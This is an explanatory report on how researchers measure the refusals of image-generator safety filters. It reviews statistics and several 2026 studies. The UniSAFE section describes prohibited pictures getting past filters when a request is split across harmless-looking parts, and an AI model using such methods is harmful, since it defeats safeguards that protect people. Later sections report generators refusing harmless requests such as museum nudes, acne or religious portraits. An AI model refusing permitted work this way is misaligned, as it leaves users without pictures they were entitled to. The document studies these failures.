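If a generator accepts every request in a category, a researcher needs at least 299 requests to conclude with 95% confidence that it refuses fewer than 1% of such requests. Many studies have far fewer in each category. Riccio and colleagues divided their 161 prompts among fourteen social topics, and most topics had between 5 and 20 prompts. A generator that accepted all five of their education prompts, for example, could still refuse nearly half of all such requests. Riccio and colleagues found some surprising refusals with these small sets, but the sets can't establish that a topic has none.

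The bound also assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose a researcher asks for a wounded soldier in a field, then in a forest, then in a street. If the filter reacts to the words "wounded soldier", the second and third requests add almost nothing to the first. A common approximation for groups of m related prompts is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Take 200 requests made from 20 subjects with ten wordings each. If r is 0, all 200 count and the bound is 1.5%. If r is 0.5, they are worth about 36 independent requests and the bound rises to about 8%. If r is 1, they are worth 20 and the bound is 14%.

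A test that produces no refusals can't be used to estimate r, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count subjects instead of prompts. Hoag and colleagues wrote nine prompts for each of 201 subjects, so their 1,809 prompts provide a good deal of evidence about the effect of wording, but much less evidence about coverage than prompts on 1,809 unrelated subjects would.

### Counting repeated attempts

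A service may refuse a prompt once and accept it a minute later, so researchers often repeat each prompt and then have to decide how many refusals count as a block. Suppose the service refuses a prompt half the time and each attempt is independent. In five attempts, the chance of five refusals is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Two researchers with identical results could therefore report that the filter almost never blocks such prompts, if they require five refusals, or that it nearly always does, if they require only one.

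| Refusal rate per attempt | All five refused | At least three refused | At least one refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% | 99.999% |

Urman and colleagues counted a prompt as blocked only if the service refused it on every attempt. They made five attempts for two generators and up to 25 for DALL·E 3. This strict rule misses many prompts that are usually refused. A prompt that the service refuses nine times out of ten has a 59% chance of counting as blocked with five attempts, and only a 7% chance with 25.

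To find out whether a determined user can get a picture at all, a researcher needs the all-refused rule, which counts a prompt as blocked only if every attempt is refused. The result of the first attempt is closer to what ordinary users experience, especially in apps that follow OpenAI's advice against automatically resending a blocked request unchanged.

The share of all attempts that the service refuses is the least distorted single number, but it can be the same for filters that behave differently. One filter might refuse every prompt in a set half the time, while another always refuses half the prompts and never refuses the others. Both refuse 50% of attempts, but under the all-five rule the first refuses 3% of prompts and the second 50%. The second pattern looks like a firm rule about certain content, while the first suggests borderline scores or varying pictures. If a study publishes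 the number of refusals for each prompt, readers can tell these patterns apart and apply a different counting rule.

When a request asks for several pictures, the filter may block only some of them. If the image check has an independent 20% chance of blocking each of four pictures, at least one will be missing in 59% of requests and all four in only 0.16%. Riccio and colleagues treat a missing picture as a kind of moderation. A refusal rate that counts only requests that return no usable picture would leave out most requests in which pictures were blocked.

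### Which prompts stand for a category

Suppose a filter refuses 5% of requests for battle paintings and 60% of requests for realistic photographs of wounds. On a test set of 80 painting requests and 20 photograph requests, its refusal rate for violence would be 16%. With the proportions reversed, the same filter's rate would be 49%. Both the percentage and any claim that the filter "covers violence" therefore apply only to the sample tested.

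Researchers cannot draw a random sample of violent requests because no agreed list of all such requests exists. They write prompts themselves, collect them from users or have a language model produce them, and each method favours certain kinds of prompt. For example, most of the prompts from Riccio and colleagues asked for a "hyperrealistic" picture of a person, so their results are informative about realistic portraits but may not apply to cartoons.

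*OVERT* (2025) measures over-blocking with a set of harmless prompts. To avoid prompts too obviously safe to cause any refusals, it ran each one eight times through Chameleon-7B, a Meta model, and used the refusal rate to select prompts. This is a sensible way to make the test demanding, since a set that every service accepts can't show which is stricter. But the resulting refusal rates will almost certainly be higher than for everyday harmless requests, and they may be highest for services whose filters resemble Chameleon's.

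The researcher's categories may also differ from the filter's. Google Cloud lists "Violence", "War & Conflict", "Firearms & Weapons" and "Death, Harm & Tragedy" as separate safety attributes for Imagen. A researcher's "violence" prompts could fall under any of these, and a service might filter some more strictly than others. Separate block rates for paintings, photographs, weapons and injuries are more useful than one average if each group is large enough.

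### Comparing in pairs

Many questions about filters are comparisons, and these are easier to answer than questions about absolute rates. If a researcher sends the same prompts to two services, an unusually harsh set affects both. The prompts on which the services disagree then carry the information. Suppose 100 prompts give these results:

| | Service B refuses | Service B accepts |
|---|---|---|
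| Service A refuses | 18 | 12 |
| Service A accepts | 2 | 68 |

Suppose a researcher sends the same 100 prompts to two services, A and B. A refuses 30 and B refuses 20. They disagree on 14 prompts, and A is the one that refuses in 12 of those cases. If the services were equally strict, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. If the researcher had instead sent a different set of 100 prompts to each service, a gap at least as large as 30 to 20 would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the same refusal rates would be much weaker evidence that A is stricter.

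Pairs can also isolate a single feature of the request. A researcher might write 50 scenes and request each one twice, once with a surgeon at work and once with a butcher. The earlier comparison between Donald Trump and other people in a swimsuit also changed one feature, but it used only one scene, so it couldn't show whether the difference would appear in others. The researcher should also intersperse the two versions, since the company may change the filter during the test.

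If two prompts that differ by one word get different results, the word matters, but the results don't show at which stage. The word may have changed how the service rewrote the prompt. Urman and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving original and rewritten prompts to two downloadable generators that don't rewrite prompts. They were studying cultural stereotypes in pictures, but the same design would work for refusals if a researcher could run the filter separately.

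Testing many categories at once also raises the risk of false findings. At a 5% significance level, one test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. For fourteen independent tests, the number of topics in the audit by Riccio and colleagues, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. If a researcher tests each topic separately on five generators, the chance rises to 97%. Readers then tend to hear only about the one striking result out of 70.

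Holm's method, which Urman and colleagues used, is one way to correct for the higher chance of false positives when running several tests. The researcher sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference) from smallest to largest. With four tests, the smallest has to be at or below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next 0.05/3 = 0.0167, then 0.025 and finally 0.05. The procedure stops at the first failure. For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04, the first two pass. The third fails, so the fourth isn't treated as significant either, although it is below 0.05.

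When a category produces zero refusals, the upper bound on its refusal rate also has to account for the number of categories tested. For 95% confidence in all fourteen bounds together, a researcher has to calculate each one with 0.05/14 instead of 0.05. With 15 requests per category, this raises the bound from 18% to 31%. A simpler way to check a surprising result is to test that category again with new prompts. These corrections deal only with chance, so if an automated judge labels the pictures, the researcher has to correct for its errors separately.

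### What a score adds

Suppose two filters both block pictures that score above 0.80 for violence, and both let through the same 20 violent pictures. Someone who sees only which pictures were blocked can't tell the filters apart, even if the first scored all 20 below 0.05 and the second scored them between 0.70 and 0.79. With those scores, the first filter apparently doesn't detect the violence in these pictures, so a developer would have to retrain or replace it. The second does detect it, and the developer could quickly fix that filter by lowering its threshold slightly, which would block all 20.

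Researchers can learn more from a filter's score than from a yes or no answer, and information theory gives a rough measure of how much more. A yes or no answer carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. If the filter refuses only 5% of requests, the average answer carries about 0.29 bits, because the researcher could nearly always have guessed it. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to one decimal place, has eleven possible values and can carry up to about 3.5 bits. When researchers compare two versions of a prompt, scores can also show that a changed word moved the picture closer to the threshold, even if the filter accepted both versions.

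Hosted services disclose few of the scores their filters assign. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes a filter that blocks responses above set confidence scores for certain attributes. According to Google Cloud, customers can request rounded scores for twelve attributes, but only for input and output that the filter has let through, so they can't see how far a blocked picture exceeded the limit. The attributes include "Health" and "Politics", but a score for politics doesn't show that the filter blocks political pictures.

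OpenAI's separate moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The score is the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category, so a high score for violence doesn't necessarily mean severe violence. OpenAI warns that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate their rules as the model changes. These scores are not the internal scores of OpenAI's image generator.

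A score of 0 can also be misleading. OpenAI's moderation service checks only text for hate and harassment, so if a developer submits a picture without text, it returns 0 for both categories, even if the picture is hateful. OpenAI supplies another field that lists which kinds of input each score applies to, and a researcher who ignores it could wrongly conclude that the service checked a category and found nothing.

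## Prompt tests of which subjects hosted services refuse

Three studies from 2026 sent planned sets of prompts to image generators and counted the results. One covered famous characters, celebrities and logos, another covered a broad range of harmful scenes, and the third covered diagrams, documents and screenshots that could help someone do harm.

### Famous characters, celebrities and logos

Hoag and colleagues picked 201 subjects that someone may hold rights in: 46 celebrities, 39 company logos, 38 superheroes and villains, 43 other comic, cartoon and manga characters, and 35 video game characters. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, generated the candidate names, and people checked the list.

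Three of the nine prompts for each subject give its name, category and origin, such as the publisher of a superhero's comics. Llama wrote the other six, which describe the subject's appearance without naming it. The researchers sent all 1,809 prompts to each of the fourteen generators and requested two pictures per prompt unless the generator refused.

The researchers identified refusals by error code. Most of the hosted services return a separate code for content moderation, so a script can tell a refusal from an overloaded server. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (popularly called Nano Banana) had no such code. It returned "unknown" for prompts that other generators had refused, so the researchers counted "unknown" as a refusal. This makes the figures for Nano Banana less certain than the others.

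The study reports the refusal rate and the occurrence rate, which is the share of all prompts that yielded a picture in which an automated judge recognised a protected subject. The judge was Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a downloadable model that can describe pictures. It checked for any protected subject, not just the requested one, and was not given the prompt. The last column below is 100% minus both rates.

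| Generator | Provider | Refused | Protected subject recognised | Picture without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Black Forest Labs (run locally) | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| PixArt-Sigma | PixArt-alpha (run locally) | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Stability AI (run locally) | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stability AI | 1% | 41% | 58% |
| Stable Image Core | Stability AI | 1% | 42% | 57% |
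| Stable Image Ultra | Stability AI | 1% | 38% | 61% |
| Imagen 4 | Google | 5% | 49% | 46% |
| Imagen 3 | Google | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| Nano Banana | Google | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| DALL·E 3 | OpenAI | 11% | 18% | 71% |
| GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Gen-4 Image | Runway | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Nova Canvas | Amazon | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| Titan Image G2 | Amazon | 50% | 17% | 33% |

The 0% rates are for downloaded models in their default set-up, so they don't measure the filter that Black Forest Labs runs on its own hosted service.

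Nano Banana and DALL·E 3 both refused 11% of the prompts, yet the judge recognised a protected subject for 45% of Nano Banana's prompts and only 18% of DALL·E 3's. Something other than refusals kept these subjects out of DALL·E 3's pictures. Prompt rewriting is a plausible cause. Hoag and colleagues note that it is the only one of the five safety measures in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 documentation whose description mentions intellectual property. DALL·E 3 may also be worse at drawing these subjects.

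Titan's low occurrence rate comes largely from its refusals. It returned pictures for only half the prompts, and the judge recognised a protected subject in 34% of those (17 out of 50), the same share as for FLUX with no filter.

### What the names reveal about the mechanism

Gen-4, Nova Canvas and Titan refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject, and nearly all the ones they accepted were for logos. Logos make up 19% of the set, so a filter that refused every named person and character but no logos would refuse 81%, close to the observed rate.

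The three services differ much more on descriptions. Given their overall rates, and 80% for named prompts, Titan must have refused about 35% of the unnamed prompts, Nova Canvas about 16% and Gen-4 about 7%. (Hoag and colleagues put the ratio between named and unnamed prompts at two to five for these services, but for Gen-4 it works out at ten or more.)

The simplest explanation for the pattern is a prompt check that detects names, using either a fixed list or a model that recognises them. But an image check could also produce more refusals for named subjects, since a generator usually draws a character more accurately when the prompt names it. Average occurrence rates were about 50% for named prompts and 27 to 28% for unnamed ones, so an image check would have had more to detect in the images from named prompts.

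The image check probably doesn't fully explain the refusals by Gen-4 and the Amazon models, though. For it to block nearly every named celebrity and character, the generator would have to draw almost all of them recognisably and the check would have to catch almost every one, whereas a check for names in the prompt would work regardless of what the generator drew. Adding a description to a named prompt also left the refusal rate about the same, as one would expect if the name alone were enough to trigger a refusal.

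The named prompts also included the subject's category and origin, so a publisher's name or the word "celebrity" may have triggered the check instead of the subject's own name. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that these details may have raised refusal rates. Testing prompts with only the name would separate the two explanations.

Titan's refusals suggest that it filters on more than a list of names. It refused 29% of the short descriptions and 42% of the long ones. More detail could help a text classifier identify the person described, or help the generator draw a likeness that an image check then blocks. The error code doesn't show which happened.

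Hoag and colleagues expected name lists to include famous subjects more often than obscure ones, but the generators refused the more popular subjects only 1.2 times as often as the less popular ones. This is weak evidence against name lists, because the "less mainstream" subjects came from Llama. A character that appears in a small language model's output isn't very obscure, and a company's list may well include it.

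### Logos, celebrities and the providers' differences

Gen-4, Nova Canvas and Titan refused only 1 to 2% of logo prompts, but roughly 30 to 70% in each of the other categories. Their makers may have chosen not to block logos because many brand names are also ordinary words, such as "Apple", or because people have legitimate reasons to show a logo. The study doesn't establish the reason, or whether the accepted logos are misses. They would be misses only if the service's policy forbids them.

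DALL·E 3 refused logos more than any other subject, at 24% overall. It refused only 6% of the long descriptions of logos and 1% of the keyword lists, so it must have refused roughly 60 to 65% of the logos requested by name. GPT Image 1, from the same company, refused at most 1% of those long descriptions and keyword lists, but about 40% of the same kinds of prompts for superheroes. An app developer who switched from DALL·E 3 to GPT Image 1 would have seen a similar overall refusal rate, but the refusals would have fallen on quite different subjects.

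Superheroes and villains were the only category in which Google's older models, Imagen 3 and 4, refused more than 5% of prompts. This is surprising because Google's guidelines describe celebrity safeguards for both prompts and pictures. A third of the celebrity prompts gave the celebrity's name, so if Imagen refused at most 5% of the whole category, it refused at most 15% of the prompts with names. It may have changed the faces instead. Nano Banana refused 39% of short descriptions of celebrities and 34% of long ones, but only 4% of the keyword lists. Its filter evidently blocks some prompts that don't name the celebrity, although the study identified Nano Banana's refusals less directly than any other model's.

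Celebrities had the lowest occurrence rate of any category even though the generators refused them relatively seldom. Hoag and colleagues illustrate the difference with 56 requests each for three subjects, four to each generator:

| Subject | Refused | Recognised by the judge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Apple logo | 4 | 34 | 18 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 |

A low occurrence rate for celebrities is poor evidence of a good celebrity filter. A written description of an actor fits many men, while Wonder Woman can be identified by her costume. The generators may also have learned few celebrity faces, or the services may alter those faces.

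Models from the same provider tend to have similar refusal rates. When Hoag and colleagues ranked the eleven hosted models by refusal rate, each provider's models were next to one another. If the provider made no difference, this would happen in only about one ranking in 2,310. Stability AI's three services are the clearest case, with rates that differ by at most one percentage point in each of the twelve combinations of category and description type for which detailed rates are available. A shared prompt check fits these rates better than an image check, which would probably have produced larger differences because three different generators would draw different pictures.

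That check may be unrelated to protected subjects, because the moderation code covers every kind of forbidden content. Only about 18 prompts make up the 1%, and a few descriptions of weapons or tight costumes could account for them. The judge recognised protected subjects for 38 to 42% of prompts to Stability's services, not far below the 44% for the company's model run locally without a filter.

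### Correcting for the judge's errors

The refusal rates come from error codes, so the judge can't affect them. The occurrence rates depend entirely on the judge, which makes many mistakes.

Hoag and colleagues tested the judge on 14,809 labelled pictures, of which 6,885 showed the subject in question (positives) and 7,924 did not (negatives). Its accuracy was 67.7% and its F1 score 71.3%. These numbers are enough to recover its two error rates. An accuracy of 67.7% means about 10,026 correct answers, and the only split that also gives an F1 of 71.3% is about 5,942 positives correctly flagged and 4,084 negatives correctly left alone:

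recall = 5,942 / 6,885 = 0.86

specificity = 4,084 / 7,924 = 0.52

Specificity is the share of negatives that the judge leaves unflagged. The result agrees with the study's description of the Qwen3-VL models as having high recall and moderate precision. If these rates applied to the main test, the judge would flag 48% of the pictures from a generator that never drew a protected subject. That is more than the 30 to 45% the study reports for most of the models.

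There is a standard correction for this kind of error. Let p be the true share of pictures with a protected subject. The judge flags a share *recall* of those, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, where f is 1 − specificity. The flagged share q is then

q = p × recall + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (recall − f)

For FLUX, q is 0.34, so p = (0.34 − 0.485) / (0.863 − 0.485) = −0.38. The share of pictures that show protected subjects can't be negative, so the error rates from the labelled set don't apply to the main test.

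The labels probably cause much of the problem. People marked whether each picture showed one particular subject, but the judge answered whether it showed any protected subject. If a web search for one superhero returned a picture of another, the label would be negative and the judge's correct "yes" would count as a mistake.

FLUX's results also rule out a uniform false positive rate of 48%. The judge flagged pictures for 1 to 4% of the prompts that described celebrities without naming them. Even if none of those pictures resembled a celebrity, the false positive rate for them was no higher than 4%. The rate could be much higher for pictures of costumed heroes or invented logos, which look more like protected subjects.

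The true value of f for the whole test is unknown, so the best one can do is to try several. The table applies the correction to the pictures each generator returned, leaving out refusals and keeping recall at 0.863:

| Assumed false positive rate | DALL·E 3 | FLUX.1-dev | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 39% | 60% |
| 4% | 20% | 36% | 58% |
| 10% | 13% | 31% | 54% |
| 20% | 0% | 21% | 48% |
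| 48% (from the labelled set) | impossible | impossible | 8% |

The three generators rank in the same order in every row that gives possible answers, so the comparison between them is fairly safe if the judge makes errors at similar rates on their pictures. The absolute levels are less reliable, and a statement such as "FLUX draws protected subjects for a third of these prompts" could be about right or far off.

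The judge's recall is also uncertain, because the positive pictures cover only 123 of the 201 subjects. The researchers excluded subjects with fewer than ten usable pictures, and the judge may do worse on those 78. The judge probably also recognises famous subjects more easily, so Hoag and colleagues warn that their figure of 1.7 times as many recognisable pictures for popular subjects may be too high.

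Both problems are fairly easy to fix. The judge already returns the name of the subject it recognises, so a script could count only pictures in which that name matches the requested one. People could also label a random sample from the main test itself. If the true false positive rate is near 10%, about 140 pictures without a protected subject would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points.

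### Refusals across a wider range of harms

*UniSAFE*, a March 2026 test by Lee and colleagues, covers violence, hate and forgery, about which tests of protected subjects reveal little. The researchers described 781 forbidden pictures and built four tasks around each: generate it from text, edit an existing picture, combine two pictures, or edit a picture over several turns. They also built three tasks around each of 1,226 forbidden texts. Because the tasks in a group share the same intended result, a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the form of the request. The study also shows that requests can get prohibited pictures past filters when each part looks harmless by itself.

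None of the downloadable models showed any sign of a working safety filter. The two commercial systems, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5, both refused requests, GPT-5 more often in every task. When asked for text, GPT-5 mostly refused at the model level, in words, while most of Gemini-2.5's refusals were system-level blocks. When asked for a picture, both systems refused only at the system level, which the study suggests may be due to extra filters around image generation.

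The distinction between written and system-level refusals depends on how the researchers sorted the replies. They counted a reply as a written refusal if its first 20 characters contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", and they checked by hand that their list of phrases was complete. They counted an error message or an empty result as a system-level refusal, although an empty result doesn't prove that a filter was responsible.

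The published harm rates also limit how many requests each system can have refused. Let a be the share of harmful results and r the share of refusals. With refusals rated 0, harmless results 1 and harmful ones k (between 2 and 3 on average), the average rating is (1 − r − a) + ka, so

r = 1 − average rating + (k − 1)a

For GPT-5's pictures from text alone, the average rating is 0.78 and a is 0.264. With k at 2, r is 48%. With k at 3, it would be 75%, but refusals and harmful results can't add up to more than 100%, so the upper limit is 74%. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other tasks:

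| Task | GPT-5: harmful | GPT-5: refused | Gemini-2.5: harmful | Gemini-2.5: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from text | 26.4% | 48–74% | 44.0% | 12–56% |
| Editing a picture | 29.0% | 33–62% | 51.6% | 0–31% |
| Combining two pictures | 34.8% | 8–43% | 43.5% | 0–25% |
| Editing over several turns | 31.3% | 34–66% | 53.9% | 0–35% |

GPT-5 refused a smaller share of requests to combine two pictures than of text-only requests, and the two ranges of refusal rates don't overlap. Its harm rate was also highest for combined pictures. The filter seems to have detected the same forbidden result less often when the request split it across two pictures and an instruction. GPT-5's harm rates for text output were much lower, between 5.5 and 12.7%.

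The comparison with Gemini may be slightly unfair. Lee and colleagues drew the input pictures with Nano Banana, the same Gemini model they tested on picture tasks, and discarded any scenario it refused. This removed some scenarios that Gemini's filter was especially likely to refuse, and probably lowered Gemini's refusal rate for editing and combining pictures.

The models did best on sexual and disturbing content and worst on illegal or dangerous activities and on violence between people without gore, such as threats or someone brandishing a weapon. These results are averages across GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 and OmniGen2. OmniGen2 has no working filter, so the averages partly reflect what it can draw. The researchers also used their own rules. A company might well allow a picture of one man threatening another, so producing one doesn't necessarily mean its filter failed.

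The study averaged ratings from three automated judges. This average correlated very closely with human ratings (0.962, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), but the correlation was based on only 20 averages, one for each combination of three models and the tasks they supported. Judges can also rank models in the same order while disagreeing about how harmful their results are. For the downloadable model SEED-X, which was excluded from the comparison with human ratings, one judge rated 2.2% of the multi-turn edits as harmful and another rated 39.0% as harmful. The study's claim that any one of the judges is sufficient is therefore too strong for absolute rates.

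### Harmful pictures that look ordinary

A filter that looks for blood or nudity will let a fake bank record through, because it contains neither. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for pictures that are harmful because of how they are used. It distinguishes five uses: guiding a dangerous action, faking evidence, imitating an app or website, borrowing the authority of an institution or expert, and making harmful ideas persuasive. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicines.

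Language models drafted 750 candidate prompts across ten areas of risk, including fraud, forged credentials and health misinformation. Five people reviewed each candidate that passed an automated check, and at least four had to approve it. The researchers sent the final 669 prompts to eleven recent generators. They counted technical failures separately from refusals.

| Generator | Provider | Refused | Completeness of the harmful content (1–5) | Usefulness for the harmful purpose (1–5) |
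|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 5.4% | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 3.6% | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 3.0% | 4.59 | 3.84 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Google | 2.8% | 4.67 | 3.91 |
| Nano Banana | Google | 2.7% | 3.93 | 3.67 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 2.5% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | ByteDance | 2.5% | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Seedream 4.5 | ByteDance | 1.9% | 4.56 | 3.87 |
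| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | xAI | 1.0% | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | Alibaba | 0.9% | 3.83 | 3.53 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | Alibaba | 0.4% | 3.68 | 3.46 |

The average refusal rate was 2.45%. GPT Image 2 refused the most, 36 of the 669 prompts, and Wan 2.7 Image refused three. Models from the same provider again had similar rates, but most neighbouring rows differ by only a few prompts.

OpenAI's models refused most often but produced the most complete harmful pictures. Zhu and colleagues found that generators that followed the prompts more closely scored higher on both harm measures. Wan drew the requested documents and diagrams less well, so its lower scores aren't evidence of a better filter.

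Refusal rates may be low partly because the instructions for writing the prompts called for placeholders instead of real dangerous steps, working credentials or sensitive personal details. A filter might reasonably treat a diagram with blank steps as less dangerous than one with real instructions. GPT Image 2's completeness score of 4.93 doesn't mean that it supplied nearly complete instructions for causing harm, because a placeholder gets full marks if the prompt requested it. The usefulness score, which takes missing details into account, averages 3.87 across the generators. Faked evidence scored lowest on usefulness, at 3.57.

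Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores of three automated judges, which were given both the prompt and the picture. In a check of 300 pictures, the automated scores differed from those of human raters by 0.20 to 0.35 points on average. This supports the automated scores better than a correlation alone would, because it tests their level as well as their order. However, the human raters also saw the prompt, so information about what a picture was meant to show may have raised both sets of scores.

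Separate image checks would often miss the pictures too. Five dedicated safety detectors, given only the picture, recognised between 1.6% and 44% of 500 harmful examples.

### The same generator in three tests

Nano Banana appears in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare its coverage of different subjects without also comparing different models:

| Study | Kind of request | Refused | Unwanted result |
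|---|---|---|---|
| Hoag and colleagues | Characters, celebrities and logos | 11% | Protected subject recognised for 45% of prompts |
| Lee and colleagues | Harmful scenes, from text alone | 12–56% | Harmful picture for 44% of prompts |
| Zhu and colleagues | Harmful documents, diagrams and screens | 2.7% | Completeness score above 4 for 25% of pictures |

Nano Banana refused harmful documents and diagrams far less often than harmful scenes. Even the lowest refusal rate compatible with the results for scenes, 12%, is more than four times the rate for documents and diagrams. The studies used different prompts on different dates, and Google may have changed the filter in between, but the gap is large and fits what is known about other services. For example, Images 2.5 blocked 89% of sexual prompts in OpenAI's own test, while GPT Image 2 refused 5% of the requests for ordinary-looking harmful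 pictures.

The subjects rank differently in the last column than they do by refusal rate. Only a quarter of the harmful documents and diagrams Nano Banana produced scored above 4 for completeness, although it had refused almost none of the requests. Nano Banana Pro, the newer model, refused about the same share, but 86% of its pictures scored above 4.

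## Harmless requests that are refused

The tests in the previous section used requests that a service might rightly refuse, so a service that refused everything would have looked perfectly safe. Lee and colleagues found that most of the harmless results they got from GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5 were refusals. Their test contained no harmless requests, so it couldn't show how often users would have those refused too. Researchers measure this by sending requests that the policy allows and counting how many fail.

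The most informative requests are close to a forbidden subject. Researchers can't distinguish a strict filter from a lenient one by requesting a garden party, which any service will draw, or explicit pornography, which most hosted services refuse. They learn more by requesting a scene from a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger. If a service refuses both this scene and photographs of real stabbings, its filter probably reacts to the blood or the dagger. If it refuses only the photographs, the filter takes some account of the setting.

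### Stigmatised people and artistic nudes

Riccio and colleagues looked for refusals that have more to do with social stigma than with safety. They began by comparing what five providers' written rules explicitly forbid. Apart from intellectual property, the comparison looks like this:

| Forbidden content | Providers whose rules mention it |
|---|---|
| Harassment and hate, explicit sexual content, violence, "shocking" content | all five |
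| Illegal activity, deception | Stability AI, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe |
| Self-harm | OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe |
| Risks for minors, privacy violations | Stability AI, Microsoft, Adobe |
| Nudity that isn't explicit | OpenAI, Midjourney |
| Defamation | Stability AI, Midjourney |
| Terrorism and extremism | Microsoft, Adobe |
| Politics, health, spam | OpenAI |

These rules don't match the tested services very well. The researchers took OpenAI's rules from a help page about DALL·E 2, but they used DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Image Creator, which had its own rules. They tested four other generators, Midjourney and three models from Stability AI, but none from Adobe.

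Each generator received the 161 prompts once, making 805 attempts in all. The services moderated about 195 of these (24.17%) in some way, most often by rejecting the prompt. This figure seems to cover all six kinds of moderation that the researchers distinguished, including returning a set with a picture missing, which would make it somewhat higher than the refusal rate.

All five generators refused every art prompt that contained "nude" or a related word, even one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. These 14 prompts led to 70 refusals, over a third of all the moderated attempts. The generators moderated about 17% of the other 735 attempts. Some of the other art prompts produced classical nudity that the image checks of Stability AI and Midjourney allowed, so Riccio and colleagues are probably right that the prompt checks relied on keywords.

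Altogether, more than half of the 161 prompts met moderation from at least one generator. Outside the art prompts, these are some of the contrasts:

| Subject | Moderated by at least one generator | Moderated by none |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | severe acne, obesity, tattoos | gender non-conforming appearance |
| Health | AIDS, leprosy, psoriasis, anorexia | (all six prompts met moderation) |
| Reproduction | breastfeeding, childbirth, menstruation | menopause, gender transition |
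| Work and crime | pole dancer, sniper, weed seller | mafia boss, assassin, marijuana seller |
| Politics | liberal, conservative and environmentalist presidents | communist dictator |
| Religion and origin | person reading the Koran, fundamentalist Muslim, person from Gaza | person reading the Bible or Torah, fundamentalist Christian or Jew, person from Israel |

None of the written rules mentions acne or obesity. Yet Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3 withheld pictures of a person with acne, and Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Image Ultra withheld pictures of an obese person. Each time, the service accepted the prompt, generated the picture and then classified it as unsafe for work. The pictures may have shown a lot of bare skin, but the researchers couldn't see them to check.

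The rules don't explain the health refusals well either. Only OpenAI listed health as a forbidden subject, but Stable Diffusion 3 moderated the most health prompts. Every generator except Midjourney rejected the prompt about anorexia. Self-harm rules often cover eating disorders, but Stability AI's rules didn't mention self-harm.

Some of the other refusals can be matched to a rule with a little effort. All the generators except Midjourney rejected a prompt for a breastfeeding baby, which a prompt check that is very strict about children and nudity would explain. Childbirth and menstruation might count as "shocking", but that category is so vague that it could justify almost any refusal.

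DALL·E 3 moderated 12 of the 13 political prompts, and no other generator moderated any. Riccio and colleagues consider this consistent with OpenAI's rule on politics, but Microsoft ran the service, and its rules didn't mention politics. For six of the 12 prompts, the only sign of moderation was that fewer than four pictures arrived, which may have had another cause. Riccio and colleagues also argue that most providers' rules should have blocked the mafia boss prompt. That is debatable, since a portrait of a criminal doesn't have to show a crime.

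The contrasts on religion and origin are the most worrying. Only three of the 20 prompts on this subject triggered moderation, and all three concerned Muslims or Gaza. Six of the 20 mention Islam, Muslims, Gaza or Palestinians. If moderation had hit three prompts at random, all three would have been among those six about 2% of the time. That figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because the calculation was done only after the pattern was noticed. With one attempt per generator, the pattern is a good reason to run a larger test with paired prompts, but it doesn't establish a bias. The same goes for the difference between the weed seller and the marijuana seller, which could be due to a keyword or to luck.

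### Harmless prompts with harmful twins

*OVERT* is a much larger test, with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. Its researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, selected harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of chatbot prompts. GPT-4o sorted them by subject, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote them as image requests. For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request for a picture of his driving record. The chatbot prompts on violence and discrimination were too mild to provoke refusals, so Gemini wrote new ones.

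Gemini then labelled each prompt as harmless or harmful, and the researchers discarded the harmful ones. Because Gemini had also produced the prompts, two of the researchers checked 100 prompts per category. They agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every category. Agreement was lowest for self-harm, where they considered about 7% of the supposedly harmless prompts harmful, so refusing those would not be a mistake.

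In the final selection, the number of times Chameleon-7B had to refuse a prompt varied by category. One refusal in eight attempts was apparently enough for a prompt about privacy, copyright, self-harm or sex, but a prompt about illegal activities needed eight. A high refusal rate for illegal activities is therefore partly due to the test's design.

To test for misses as well, the researchers had Gemini make small changes to 1,800 of the harmless prompts to turn them into harmful ones. They kept 1,785 after filtering. People who checked a sample of 200 considered 4.5% of them harmless.

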